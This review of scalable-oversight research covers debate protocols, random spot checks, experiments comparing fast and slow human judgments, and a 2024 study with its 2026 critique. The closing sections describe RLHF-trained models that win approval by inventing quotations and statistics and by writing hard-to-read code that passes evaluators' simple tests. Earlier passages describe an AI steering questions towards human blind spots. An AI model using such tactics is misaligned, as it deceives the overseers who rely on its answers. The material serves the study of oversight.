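*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in the other side's argument. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims and their combinations. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. Each round compares Bob's earlier probability for the subclaim with the one his new probabilities imply. Alice gains if he erred in the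 direction she named and loses if he erred in the other. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the next step reveals whether that subclaim is true, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

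Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't gain by challenging, using an amount of computation tied to hers. Apart from a small margin, the only reward she can then count on is an opening one for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, and her best way to get it is to answer correctly. The bound on Bob's computation grows by a factor of eight or more with each extra subclaim, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

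An honest Alice needs an argument that is stable. If each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the verdict on the main claim may change with probability at most ρε, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. One study in six could turn out to be badly flawed without changing the conclusion, and ρ is 4. (These definitions come from the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem.)

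An argument that needs every part to be right is much less stable. Suppose one of its ten parts, chosen at random, is wrong. Each part then has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the whole argument is certain to fail, so ρ is 10. With three rounds of splitting, training would need on the order of 10³ = 1,000 debates to produce a useful signal, which is no better than searching for the flaw at random. With ρ = 4, it would need about 64. In the expense audit, the exact total depends on every part being right, while a claim that most of the spending was legitimate is closer to the more stable kind of argument.

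The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are right or wrong, which protects the judge from obfuscation but also rules out some answers that a person with enough time would accept. In the same discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes admired the proof but wrote that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes and Christiano originally asked how to tell honest unstable arguments from dishonest ones, but the protocol rejects both. Nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments, and AISI lists a trial of the protocol with human participants among its open problems.

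### Whether errors in small judgments add up

In the bridge example, suppose each of the 781 judgments is right 99% of the time and the final answer needs all of them to be right. The final answer would then be right about once in 2,500 attempts. Asking five people each question and taking the majority answer would raise the success rate to about 99%, but would require five times as many judgments. Brown-Cohen and Irving use a similar majority-vote construction, which goes back to John von Neumann, to show that enough independent evidence yields a stable argument.

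Voting corrects only independent mistakes, so it doesn't help when judges share a weakness such as trusting a confident tone. Even judges without a shared bias may not be accurate enough. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest physics arguments, and in some of them the judge had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. They think that requirement is probably unreasonable.

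In a debate, the judge may decide only one step, which leaves fewer chances for a mistake, but one of the debaters chooses that step. Suppose judges are reliably wrong about 10 of the 1,000 expense claims. A random check would land on one of these 1% of the time. A dishonest challenger who knew which ones they were could defeat a correct audit in every debate by picking one of them. The alignment team at UK AISI raises the same concern about theoretical guarantees that allow a small share of failures. Learning theory usually treats those failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI might choose when they occur. The team hopes to find protocols that stop an AI from steering questions towards human blind spots.

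### Judging a few cases at length

With random selection, the AI no longer makes that choice. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful, and show that a single AI can sometimes do without an opponent. Their main condition is robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same if a small share of the human judgments are wrong. The judge then spot-checks the judgments, and a mathematical procedure checks how the AI combined them.

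Suppose the audit's answer would change only if at least 100 of the 1,000 expense verdicts were wrong. Then, if the answer is wrong, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of catching at least one mistake. But a single wrong verdict can change the exact total, and 44 checks would catch it only about 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, because some answers depend on every judgment being right.

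Random checks can also cover whole answers. If a judge spends five hours on each of a random 2% of answers, the average is six minutes per answer. People or models quickly predict the slow verdict on every answer, without knowing which ones the judge will examine, and earn a reward for accuracy on the answers the judge examines. Multiplying that reward by 50 keeps the average incentive the same as if the judge examined everything. Developers could then train on the predictions.

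*Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial of this idea with people. Elizabeth Van Norstrand, an independent researcher, chose ten claims from a history of industrial development in Western Europe and added one about the book's overall reliability. She spent three minutes on a first estimate for each claim. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She went on to research eight of the claims, chosen at random.

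A group of 19 forecasters, many of them experienced, predicted Van Norstrand's verdicts about as well as someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens. Her own three-minute estimates did much worse, roughly like giving 5% to an event that happens. Online crowdworkers also did much worse, although they worked under several disadvantages. The organisers call the trial an exploration, not a rigorous experiment. Van Norstrand read the forecasters' sources, though not their predictions, before reaching her verdicts, which may have brought her verdicts closer to the predictions. The experienced group also cost about 20% more per question than asking her directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions, so a smaller group might have been cheaper. Since she researched most of the claims, the trial didn't show how well forecasters do when a judge checks only a few.

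Bets can help the judge decide which cases to think about at length. Suppose two AI advisers disagree about whether she would accept a claim after an hour's thought. If both would bet at nearly the same odds, she can adopt those odds and skip the hour of thought. If each is 75% sure of winning, each will risk three points to gain one, so she can accept both bets. After an hour's thought, she collects three points from the loser and pays one to the winner. If points stand for minutes of her attention and the advisers have a limited supply, they can't keep using her time on weak claims.

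Both schemes reward predictions of what the judge will believe, so they are only as good as her slow judgment. Random checks also rarely catch rare failures. If the judge examines 2% of answers and one answer in 1,000 has a certain fault, she will see that fault about once in every 50,000 answers the model gives.

### Deliberation that resists splitting

Some deliberation may depend on things the person can't put into words. In an extreme hypothetical case, a woman's brain contains a secret number and a scrambling function, and she can't inspect either. Whenever she considers something, the function mixes it with the number, produces a thought and changes the number. She can learn what she will think after 1,000 rounds by going through them all. Asking 1,000 other people to do one round each won't help, because none of them has her number, and a good scrambling function is practically impossible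 for a model to learn from examples. Someone who changes her mind about a moral question after a month of reading may be in a milder version of this position.

Real deliberation is probably easier to predict than a scrambling function, since friends can often guess how someone will come to see a question. This is a better reply to the objection than saying that a person can always ignore her AI helpers, and so should do at least as well as she would alone in the same time. That reply compares her only with what she would conclude alone in five minutes, and the objection is about what she would conclude after a month. It is unclear how predictable deliberation is, and researchers can test this only on deliberations short enough for someone to complete.

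Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising over many examples. Debate can check the first kind. For the second, they think people may have to find ways to trust what a model has learned without checking each conclusion through debate. The hidden-state objection applies less to random deep checks, because a real person completes the whole deliberation in the sampled cases. But if hidden states matter a great deal, it may be too hard for anyone to predict what she would conclude in the cases she doesn't examine.

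## People judging the same question at several time limits

In 2017, the research organisation Ought and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were recording how people's judgments about a question change as they get more time. They wanted to know whether software could use people's answers after a few seconds to predict what a person would conclude after hours of work. Ought's web page for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, compares this prediction task to the early distillation step in amplification.

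### The pilot study

The pilot used two tasks. One was Fermi estimation, or back-of-the-envelope calculation, in which people judged quantities without looking anything up, such as whether a bushpig weighs less than 99 kg or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. In the other, they judged whether a politician's claim was true, using a restricted version of Google. Verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact served as the answer key. Each task had 500 questions, half of them true, and the researchers recruited 250 people for each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

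Participants gave a probability within a very short time limit and could then revise it three times as they got more time. The cumulative limits were 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for estimation, and 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for political claims. Evans reports that accuracy rose from 59% at the first limit to 79% at the last on estimation, and from 56% to 65% on political claims. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 51% or 52%, so the quickest judgments contained a little information.

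The bonus payments depended on squared error, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Someone who always says 50% has an error of 0.25. Extra time reduced the error on estimation, mainly among the more accurate participants. On political claims, the average error rose because confidence grew faster than accuracy.

For example, a judge who is right 65% of the time does best by claiming 65% confidence, which gives an error of about 0.23. Claiming 80% raises the error to 0.25, the same as a 50% guess, and claiming 100% raises it to 0.35. A judge who is right 79% of the time can claim complete certainty and still beat the 50% guess, with an error of 0.21. Ordinary RLHF comparisons record only which answer a rater prefers, so this kind of overconfidence would do little damage there. It could do more in a scheme that gives extra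 weight to strong preferences.

Most people didn't change sides. On political claims, 12% of judgments crossed the 50% line between the first limit and the second, 11% between the second and third, and 5% between the third and fourth, even though the last interval was twice as long as all the earlier ones combined. For estimation, the figures were 13%, 13% and 6%. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving on political claims after about 200 seconds.

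Participants also used much less time than they were allowed, and few spent the full nine minutes on a political claim. The 65% is therefore weak evidence of what nine minutes of steady research would achieve. The researchers invited people to continue after ten questions only if they had got at least 70% right, so better judges supplied more of the data.

Evans also tested how to divide a fixed budget between quick and slower judgments. Software predicted the final verdicts better from a mix of about two quick judgments for every slower one than from a mix of about ten to one. The comparison covered only 500 questions per task, but it suggests that quick judgments can't fully replace ones that involve calculation or research.

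### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

For the main experiment in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues switched from paid workers to volunteers who wanted to improve their probability judgments, because they couldn't find a payment scheme that reliably rewarded honest effort. Paid workers could look up the answers to estimation questions or enter 50% every time.

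Each volunteer judged a question three times. For estimation questions, they had 15 seconds, then another 60, then another 180. For political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 estimation questions, and 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 political claims.

The researchers then tested whether algorithms could predict withheld slow judgments. In the hardest version, the training data included the slow judgment for only 3% of person-question pairs. This imitates a developer who buys many fast judgments and very few slow ones. Several algorithms used collaborative filtering, which can predict, for example, how someone will rate a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Another pooled everyone's judgments on a question and fitted a straight line to how they changed over time.

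The table gives the average squared gap between the predicted slow judgment and the one the person actually made. Lower is better.

| Prediction method | Political claims, all slow judgments in training | Political claims, 3% in training | Estimation, all in training | Estimation, 3% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled straight line | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering (matrix factorisation) | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
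| Collaborative filtering (nearest neighbours) | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Collaborative filtering (neural network) | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Predict people's average judgment, given the true answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

An error of 0.137 means that the prediction typically missed by about 37 percentage points. With few slow judgments to learn from, the best algorithms reduced the typical miss to about 36 points on political claims and 33 on estimation. Holding back 97% of the slow judgments made little difference on political claims, but this is weak support for relying on quick feedback, because the algorithms had gained little even from the full set.

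The pooled line performed about as well as any other method, even though it used no information about who was answering or what the question said. It therefore couldn't make predictions for a question that nobody had judged yet, and a reward model constantly has to score new answers.

### Why the dataset failed, and what has changed since

Evans and colleagues say their dataset is unlikely to be a good test of methods for predicting slow judgments. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. A "slow" judgment could take under 30 seconds, since volunteers were free to stop early. People who were confident at first rarely changed their judgments.

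They also found it hard to tell skilled judges from lucky ones. Half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good at estimation. The answers contained little information because many questions were so easy that people answered with near certainty, and others were so hard that people stayed close to 50%.

They suggest using tasks that need more thought and reward each extra bit of work, collecting many more judgments from each person, and asking for richer answers than a probability. They had started on a third task that fits this description, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper would be for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. In the talk, Evans had already listed another idea for future work, asking people which of two options is better. RLHF raters make this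 same kind of judgment, so it would have brought the project much closer to the J_t this subject now needs.

Their language models were another weak point because, with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models memorised the training examples instead of learning what makes a question hard. Current language models can interpret such questions without being trained on them, recall many of the relevant facts, and do the web research. Evans and colleagues expected a strong language and reasoning model to improve the predictions, because it could work out the true answers.

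The last two rows of the table suggest that this alone would help only moderately. Predicting the truth with certainty did far worse than predicting 50%, because people's slow judgments were often hesitant or wrong. Predicting the average judgment for true and false claims separately worked better, but for estimation it was barely better than the best algorithm that had few slow judgments and no access to the truth. Predicting a person's slow judgment requires information about which truths people miss and which falsehoods convince them. Current models may well be much better at this too, but testing them would require new data. The old political claims would be a poor test because a model may have memorized the published verdicts.

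Ought has discontinued the web app that collected the judgments, but the data are still public in a code repository also called *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

### A reading test that separates skimmers from readers

A much larger gap between fast and slow judgments appears in a dataset of reading questions. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that people can answer only if they understand a whole text, so that AI models couldn't answer them by finding one relevant sentence. They hired 22 writers, mostly with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write four-option multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words.

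Pang and colleagues used a time limit to identify hard questions. Five people first read each question and its options with no time limit. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer. Another three or five people read the entire text carefully and answered without a limit. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong but the careful readers agreed on an answer, the question was classed as hard and its writer received a bonus.

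Hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time, and careful readers 91.2%. Random guessing would score 25%. The hurried readers got 83.8% right on test questions that a keyword search could answer, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their lower score. Of the 6,737 questions in the final dataset, 3,360 were hard. One hard question was how a character called Sara feels about a car advert, and the right answer is that she regrets reacting before watching all of it.

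The gap is partly a product of the design. The answer key came from the votes of careful readers and the question's writer, so the 91.2% measures agreement among people who took their time. Pang and colleagues also discarded questions that careful readers found ambiguous or that had no majority answer, about one in nine of the total. As a check, they gave 367 of the remaining questions to three new readers each, whose majority vote matched the key 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on the hard questions. Longer readings therefore usually led different people to the same answer, which is what a developer would want from J_t, but ordinary chatbot requests haven't been filtered in this way.

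A careful reader spent 50 to 60 minutes on a text and its 20 questions, or at most three minutes per question, including the time to answer three extra questions about the quality of each one. That is only about four times the limit for hurried readers. The time per question is this low mostly because the careful reader reads the text once for all 20 questions. A rater could save time in the same way by judging 20 answers about the same document, but not if each answer were on a new topic.

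Failing under a time limit is only a rough sign that a question needs a lot of reading. Careful readers said that at least a third of the text was necessary for 26.1% of the hard questions, only slightly more than the 21.7% of easy ones. With only five hurried readers per question, chance must have decided some of the classifications. Hurried readers' accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, and Pang and colleagues think the readers had found better ways to search. Later sections describe experiments in which researchers gave hurried readers an AI assistant or trained models on these questions.

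### Headlines under time pressure

Psychologists have studied time pressure mostly on shorter tasks, often judging news headlines. In *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), people had seven seconds to judge whether a headline was accurate while holding a pattern of dots in memory. Immediately afterwards, they saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. With more thought, they believed fewer false headlines, but their belief in true ones didn't fall in the same way.

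The experiment tested the theory that people use extra thinking to defend their own political side, which would make considered judgments more partisan than quick ones. Bago and colleagues found no sign of this. People favoured headlines that suited their politics by the same amount before and after deliberation.

They also compared these people with others who judged each headline only once, with no time limit. On politically neutral headlines, and on those that went against a person's politics, people who had first given a quick answer gave less accurate final answers than those who hadn't, seemingly because of the quick answer. In the Ought and Oxford experiments, every slow judgment followed a quick one by the same person, so those experiments may underestimate what extra time can do.

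The loss of accuracy from hurrying can be small. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) gave 378 people six seconds per headline and 382 others as long as they wanted. The hurried group was right 69.6% of the time and the other group 72.7%. In a pilot without a limit, people typically took about seven seconds, so the six-second limit removed little of the time they would have used.

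In this experiment, time pressure made people worse at recognising both true and false headlines. Both groups tended to call headlines false, and the time limit didn't change how strongly. Bago and colleagues had found that people who judge quickly are too ready to believe false headlines in particular. The difference matters for training because a consistent bias towards accepting falsehoods wouldn't cancel out over many ratings.

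In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) went outside the usual online experiment and found a result closer to that of Bago and colleagues. For two weeks, 110 people received live news on their phones three times a day. GPT-4 had inserted false information into some of the items. Participants sometimes had only seven seconds to read an item, but they could always take their time over the rating. On a five-point scale, the short reading time raised the perceived accuracy of false news by 0.22 and had no clear effect on true news. The gap in perceived accuracy between true and false items shrank by about a quarter.

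Time pressure doesn't make every bias worse. People tend to believe a statement more when they have encountered it before, and Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) report in *Judging fast and slow* that this effect is no stronger when people have to judge quickly. Giving raters more time may therefore do little to stop them from believing an answer because its claims are familiar.

### Moral choices and preferences

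The evidence is weaker for judgments that have no answer key. In a 2012 experiment, four anonymous players could each contribute money to a common project, and those who had to decide quickly gave 8.6 percentage points more than those who had to wait. This seemed to show that people are generous by instinct and become selfish on reflection. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new attempts and found a difference of −0.37 percentage points, which is practically zero.

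The replication also shows how an analysis can make time pressure appear to have an effect. About 66% of the hurried players missed their deadline. When the researchers dropped everyone who broke the time rules, as the original study had done, a difference of 10.37 points appeared. The players who answered in time probably differed from those who didn't, and may have been more generous under any time limit. An experiment on raters would have the same problem if it discarded late ratings, because the hurried group would then contain only naturally fast raters.

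Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) argued in *Is intuition really cooperative?* that the failed replication couldn't settle the question because so many people had ignored the time limit. Their own tests, designed to avoid this problem, supported the idea that quick decisions are more cooperative. Given this dispute, we can't assume that slow moral judgments differ from fast ones in a known direction.

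Simply recording how long people take is even harder to interpret. *Spontaneous Giving under Structural Inequality* cites research that linked long decision times to conflict between options, but didn't show that people had thought more deeply. Decision times also vary with the details of a moral dilemma. In *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, participants who had only part of the relevant information took about 17 seconds to make the utilitarian choice (the one with the best overall outcome) in dilemmas with personal involvement, and about 9 seconds to make the other choice. In impersonal dilemmas the order reversed, with about 8 seconds for the utilitarian choice and 12 for the other. Someone who saw only half of the experiment would draw the wrong conclusion about which choice comes from slow thinking.

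One small experiment on matters of taste found that hurrying makes people favour what is immediately pleasant. In *Decision making* (2007), 60 people rated how pleasant various options were and later chose between them. Those told to hurry scored 42.8 on a scale where 30 is chance and 50 means always choosing the more pleasant option, while the others scored 40.0. If raters of AI answers do the same, quick ratings would favour agreeable answers a little more than considered ratings. This is a large extrapolation from an experiment with 30 people per group and no AI answers.

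People also contradict themselves when the time limit stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choices between AI answers after three days, and about a third of the choices changed. Those who had called one answer only slightly better were especially inconsistent, so the researchers kept only the comparisons in which people had called one answer much better. With that much inconsistency, a longer review could reverse a third of quick preferences even if the extra time had no effect. A study of reversal rates needs a group that judges twice at the same speed to separate ordinary inconsistency from the effect of deliberation.

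### How people spread their time

People tend to slow down when they notice a conflict. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people choose between two shares on the advice of four experts with known records. For example, the most reliable expert might favour share A while two less reliable ones favoured share B. Across the 60 choices, people took longer and felt less sure when the advice was more evenly balanced.

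Instructions to deliberate raised the average time from 5.6 to 9.2 seconds and the share of correct choices from 87% to 91%. Unlike the people who judged political claims, participants who deliberated weren't more confident than the others. The same model best fitted most people's quick choices and most people's careful ones, so deliberation probably helped them apply the same method of reasoning with fewer mistakes.

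Long decision times can also be a sign that people found the choice difficult. In *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* (2022), people compared the quality of images and explained their choices. Those who took longer named fewer good points in the image they chose, which suggests they had struggled to find a reason to prefer it.

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports similar timing data for AI answers. Raters with relevant education scored short answers to questions about climate change. They generally spent longer on the substance of an answer, such as its accuracy and completeness, than on its presentation. Among the substantive criteria, they scored accuracy fastest, which is a little worrying because accuracy can require a lot of checking. The instructions allowed raters to consult outside sources briefly but advised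 against extensive research.

Raters also gave high scores faster than low ones. This is partly because they had to say what was wrong when they gave a low score, but the pattern also held among the better scores, where they didn't. Good answers may be quicker to rate because nothing in them looks odd, but the same is true of answers with well-hidden errors. Raters who slow down only when something looks odd will approve those errors quickly.

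A developer might be able to use the recorded time to judge which ratings deserve more trust. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested a similar idea, treating quick choices between AI answers as a sign of strong preferences. Response time was a weak signal, even when the researchers compared times only among texts of similar length. Agreement between annotators worked better, as did asking annotators how strongly they preferred an answer.

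Total time also doesn't show what raters were looking at. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how people read a prompt and two answers before choosing. In one example, the prompt asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digresses into a remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. The annotator focused on that remark, then chose the answer containing it as more helpful. The trace doesn't show whether the annotator found the remark funny, misunderstood it or had another reason, but spending more time on it didn't lead them to reject the answer.

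### When more time helps

Several of these experiments report accuracy both with little time and with more, so readers can compare how many mistakes the extra time removed. The last column gives the net reduction in errors, after subtracting any new mistakes people made with the extra time.

| Task | Faster condition | Slower condition | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long text (Pang and colleagues) | 45 seconds with the text | No limit | 48% to 91% | 83% |
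| Fermi estimation (Evans) | 5 seconds | Up to 320 seconds | 59% to 79% | 49% |
| Choosing between shares (Forst and Glöckner) | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate | 87% to 91% | 31% |
| Political claims (Evans) | 20 seconds | Up to 540 seconds | 56% to 65% | 20% |
| News headlines (Sultan and colleagues) | 6 seconds | No limit | 70% to 73% | 10% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, partly because guessing would give a score of only 25% on the reading questions and about 50% on most of the others. Still, the length of the slow condition doesn't explain the order of the rows. People who had up to nine minutes to judge a political claim gained less than people who spent four extra seconds choosing between shares.

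How the participants could use the time explains more. The text contains the answer to every reading question, so anyone who reads it all has a good chance of finding it. Participants could break an estimation problem into smaller ones and work through them on a scratchpad. A political claim may depend on which years someone counts or what "cut" means, and a few minutes of searching won't always settle that. Thinking longer about a headline adds no new evidence about the event.

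For AI answers, this suggests that longer review should help most when raters can find the errors by reading the answer or checking it against a document they have. For example, a summary might contradict its source, or the steps of a plan might not fit together. Longer review should help less when raters need expertise or outside evidence they can't get in the time allowed. When two answers are about equally good, more time may change the rater's choice without improving it, but the choice matters little.

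The risk of false confidence seems greatest when people can keep collecting arguments but can't easily check whether their conclusion is right. This was true of the political claims, where confidence rose throughout but even the best judges stopped getting more accurate after a few minutes. The problem didn't appear when people chose between shares, perhaps because all the evidence was on the screen from the start. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments differ in many other ways. For now, a developer who pays for longer reviews should check whether accuracy has improved rather than rely on reviewers' reported confidence.

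In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to fool the judges. The reading questions are a partial exception, because their writers received feedback after each round and earned more for questions that hurried readers got wrong. Even so, the hurried readers improved during the project. But each writer composed a few hundred questions at most, while an AI model in training can try far more answers on a reward model trained on hurried people's judgments.

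## Experiments that train a model and test it with a stricter judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at winning approval from people who have only a few minutes to judge. People approved more of the models' answers after the training, but hardly any more of the answers were right. In 2026, other researchers examined the code and found training faults that make this result much harder to interpret.

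### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures what the developers want, here a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human one. Training uses only this substitute, so a policy that ends up misleading people must have found weaknesses that the substitute shares with human judges. The human reward corresponds to J_s, and the oracle reward stands in for J_t.

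One task used the QuALITY reading questions, with the four options cut to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, built on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, had to pick an option and argue for it. Careful readers had produced the answer key, so it reasonably approximates slow judgment. The other task was to write short Python programs for algorithmic problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

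For the reading questions, the researchers tried two training rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and the other from a general reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two models replied better to their prompt. No large collection of human verdicts existed for the programs, so the researchers ran a pilot and saw that their evaluators typically checked code by writing two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This crude rule agreed with the evaluators (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63), and better than the complete set of tests did (0.49).

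The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programs were evaluated by ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

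| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

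The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on programs after it (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the increase in errors. Error rates rose for most evaluators in all three settings (71%, 76% and 90%), not just for a few gullible people.

### How the trained models misled people

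One reading question was about what would happen if money moved towards open-access journals. The starting model and the trained model both argued for the wrong option, that publishers would gain funds. The starting model's argument was vague, while the trained model invented quotations full of statistics, including a claim that open access would add $16 billion a year to the US economy. An evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

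The starting model's mistakes were also easier to spot, partly because it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, its faulty reasoning about causes was harder to notice, and it was better at picking out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

Wrong programs from the starting model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests and the starting model's program passed 58%, but the evaluators caught only the starting model's mistake. The trained model used fewer separate functions and more tangled loops and conditions. This made its code harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the code was good at passing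 simple ones. It also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

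### Whose time was limited

Only the people who tested the models had a time limit. The raters who trained the task-specific reward model had none and were told to do their best. Chatbot Arena users can also take as long as they like, although Wen and colleagues suggest that they may spend only about a minute. The programming reward came from running tests. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on short judgments. That would require at least two policies that differed only in how long their raters had.

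It also doesn't show what the same evaluators would have thought after half an hour. Careful readers usually agree on the answers to QuALITY questions, so with more time the evaluators would probably have spotted many of the false arguments. But those careful readers hadn't just read a persuasive case for the wrong option, and one of the headline experiments suggested that a first impression can distort later judgment.

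Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the oracle reward itself and had people judge a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original training rewards. On the reading questions, these policies often gave unconvincing arguments, because nothing rewarded the argument, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. On programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. These results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably mislead people and that the choice of reward matters a lot. But the oracle reward differed from the original training rewards in much more than the time spent judging.

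### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first re-ran the reading experiment because they wanted to build on it. They saw the same pattern in training, with the reward rising while accuracy fell somewhat. But in each run, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model they had downloaded already chose B 88.5% of the time.

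This led Chandna and colleagues to examine the code, where they found that neither reward model was given the story. Each scored an argument using only the question, the options and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check its quotations against the story. A table in the original paper's appendix omits the story from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of the story. A reader could therefore hardly have worked out from the table that the reward models lacked it.

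The policy saw only the first 480 or so tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of each story, because the code cut off the rest. The full passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave both versions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which judged that the shortened one no longer settled the question in 86 to 88% of the examples. The policy therefore had to guess most of the time, and the reward model couldn't penalise it for inventing evidence afterwards.

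They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full story to both models. This required a newer policy, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%.

Another run restored the cuts to the story but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking had disappeared, which depends on defining it as a fall in accuracy. In the original paper's human trials, approval rose while accuracy barely changed, and a flat accuracy curve is compatible with that. The run also suggests that the missing text wasn't the only cause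 of the original fall, since accuracy didn't fall in this run even though the text was still missing. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed.

The re-examination covered one of the three settings and included no human trials, so it does not show whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes became more convincing. If they did, by as much as in the original experiment, people would be much worse at spotting wrong answers but would still be misled slightly less often overall. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong and people would accept 47% of those, so about 24% of all answers would be wrong and accepted. After training, 28% would be wrong and people would accept 70% of those, or about 20% of all answers.

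The programming experiment had milder faults of the same kind. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain a model in this setting. Dense code might explain why evaluators found the programs hard to read. It seems less likely to explain why wrong programs passed the evaluators' simple tests, since the reward directly encouraged this.

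### The reply, and what survives

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to imitate flawed supervision. They pointed out that they hadn't told the model to deceive people or trained it on examples of deception, and that judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including a tool that showed which quotations were genuine. They also object that the original paper presented its training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

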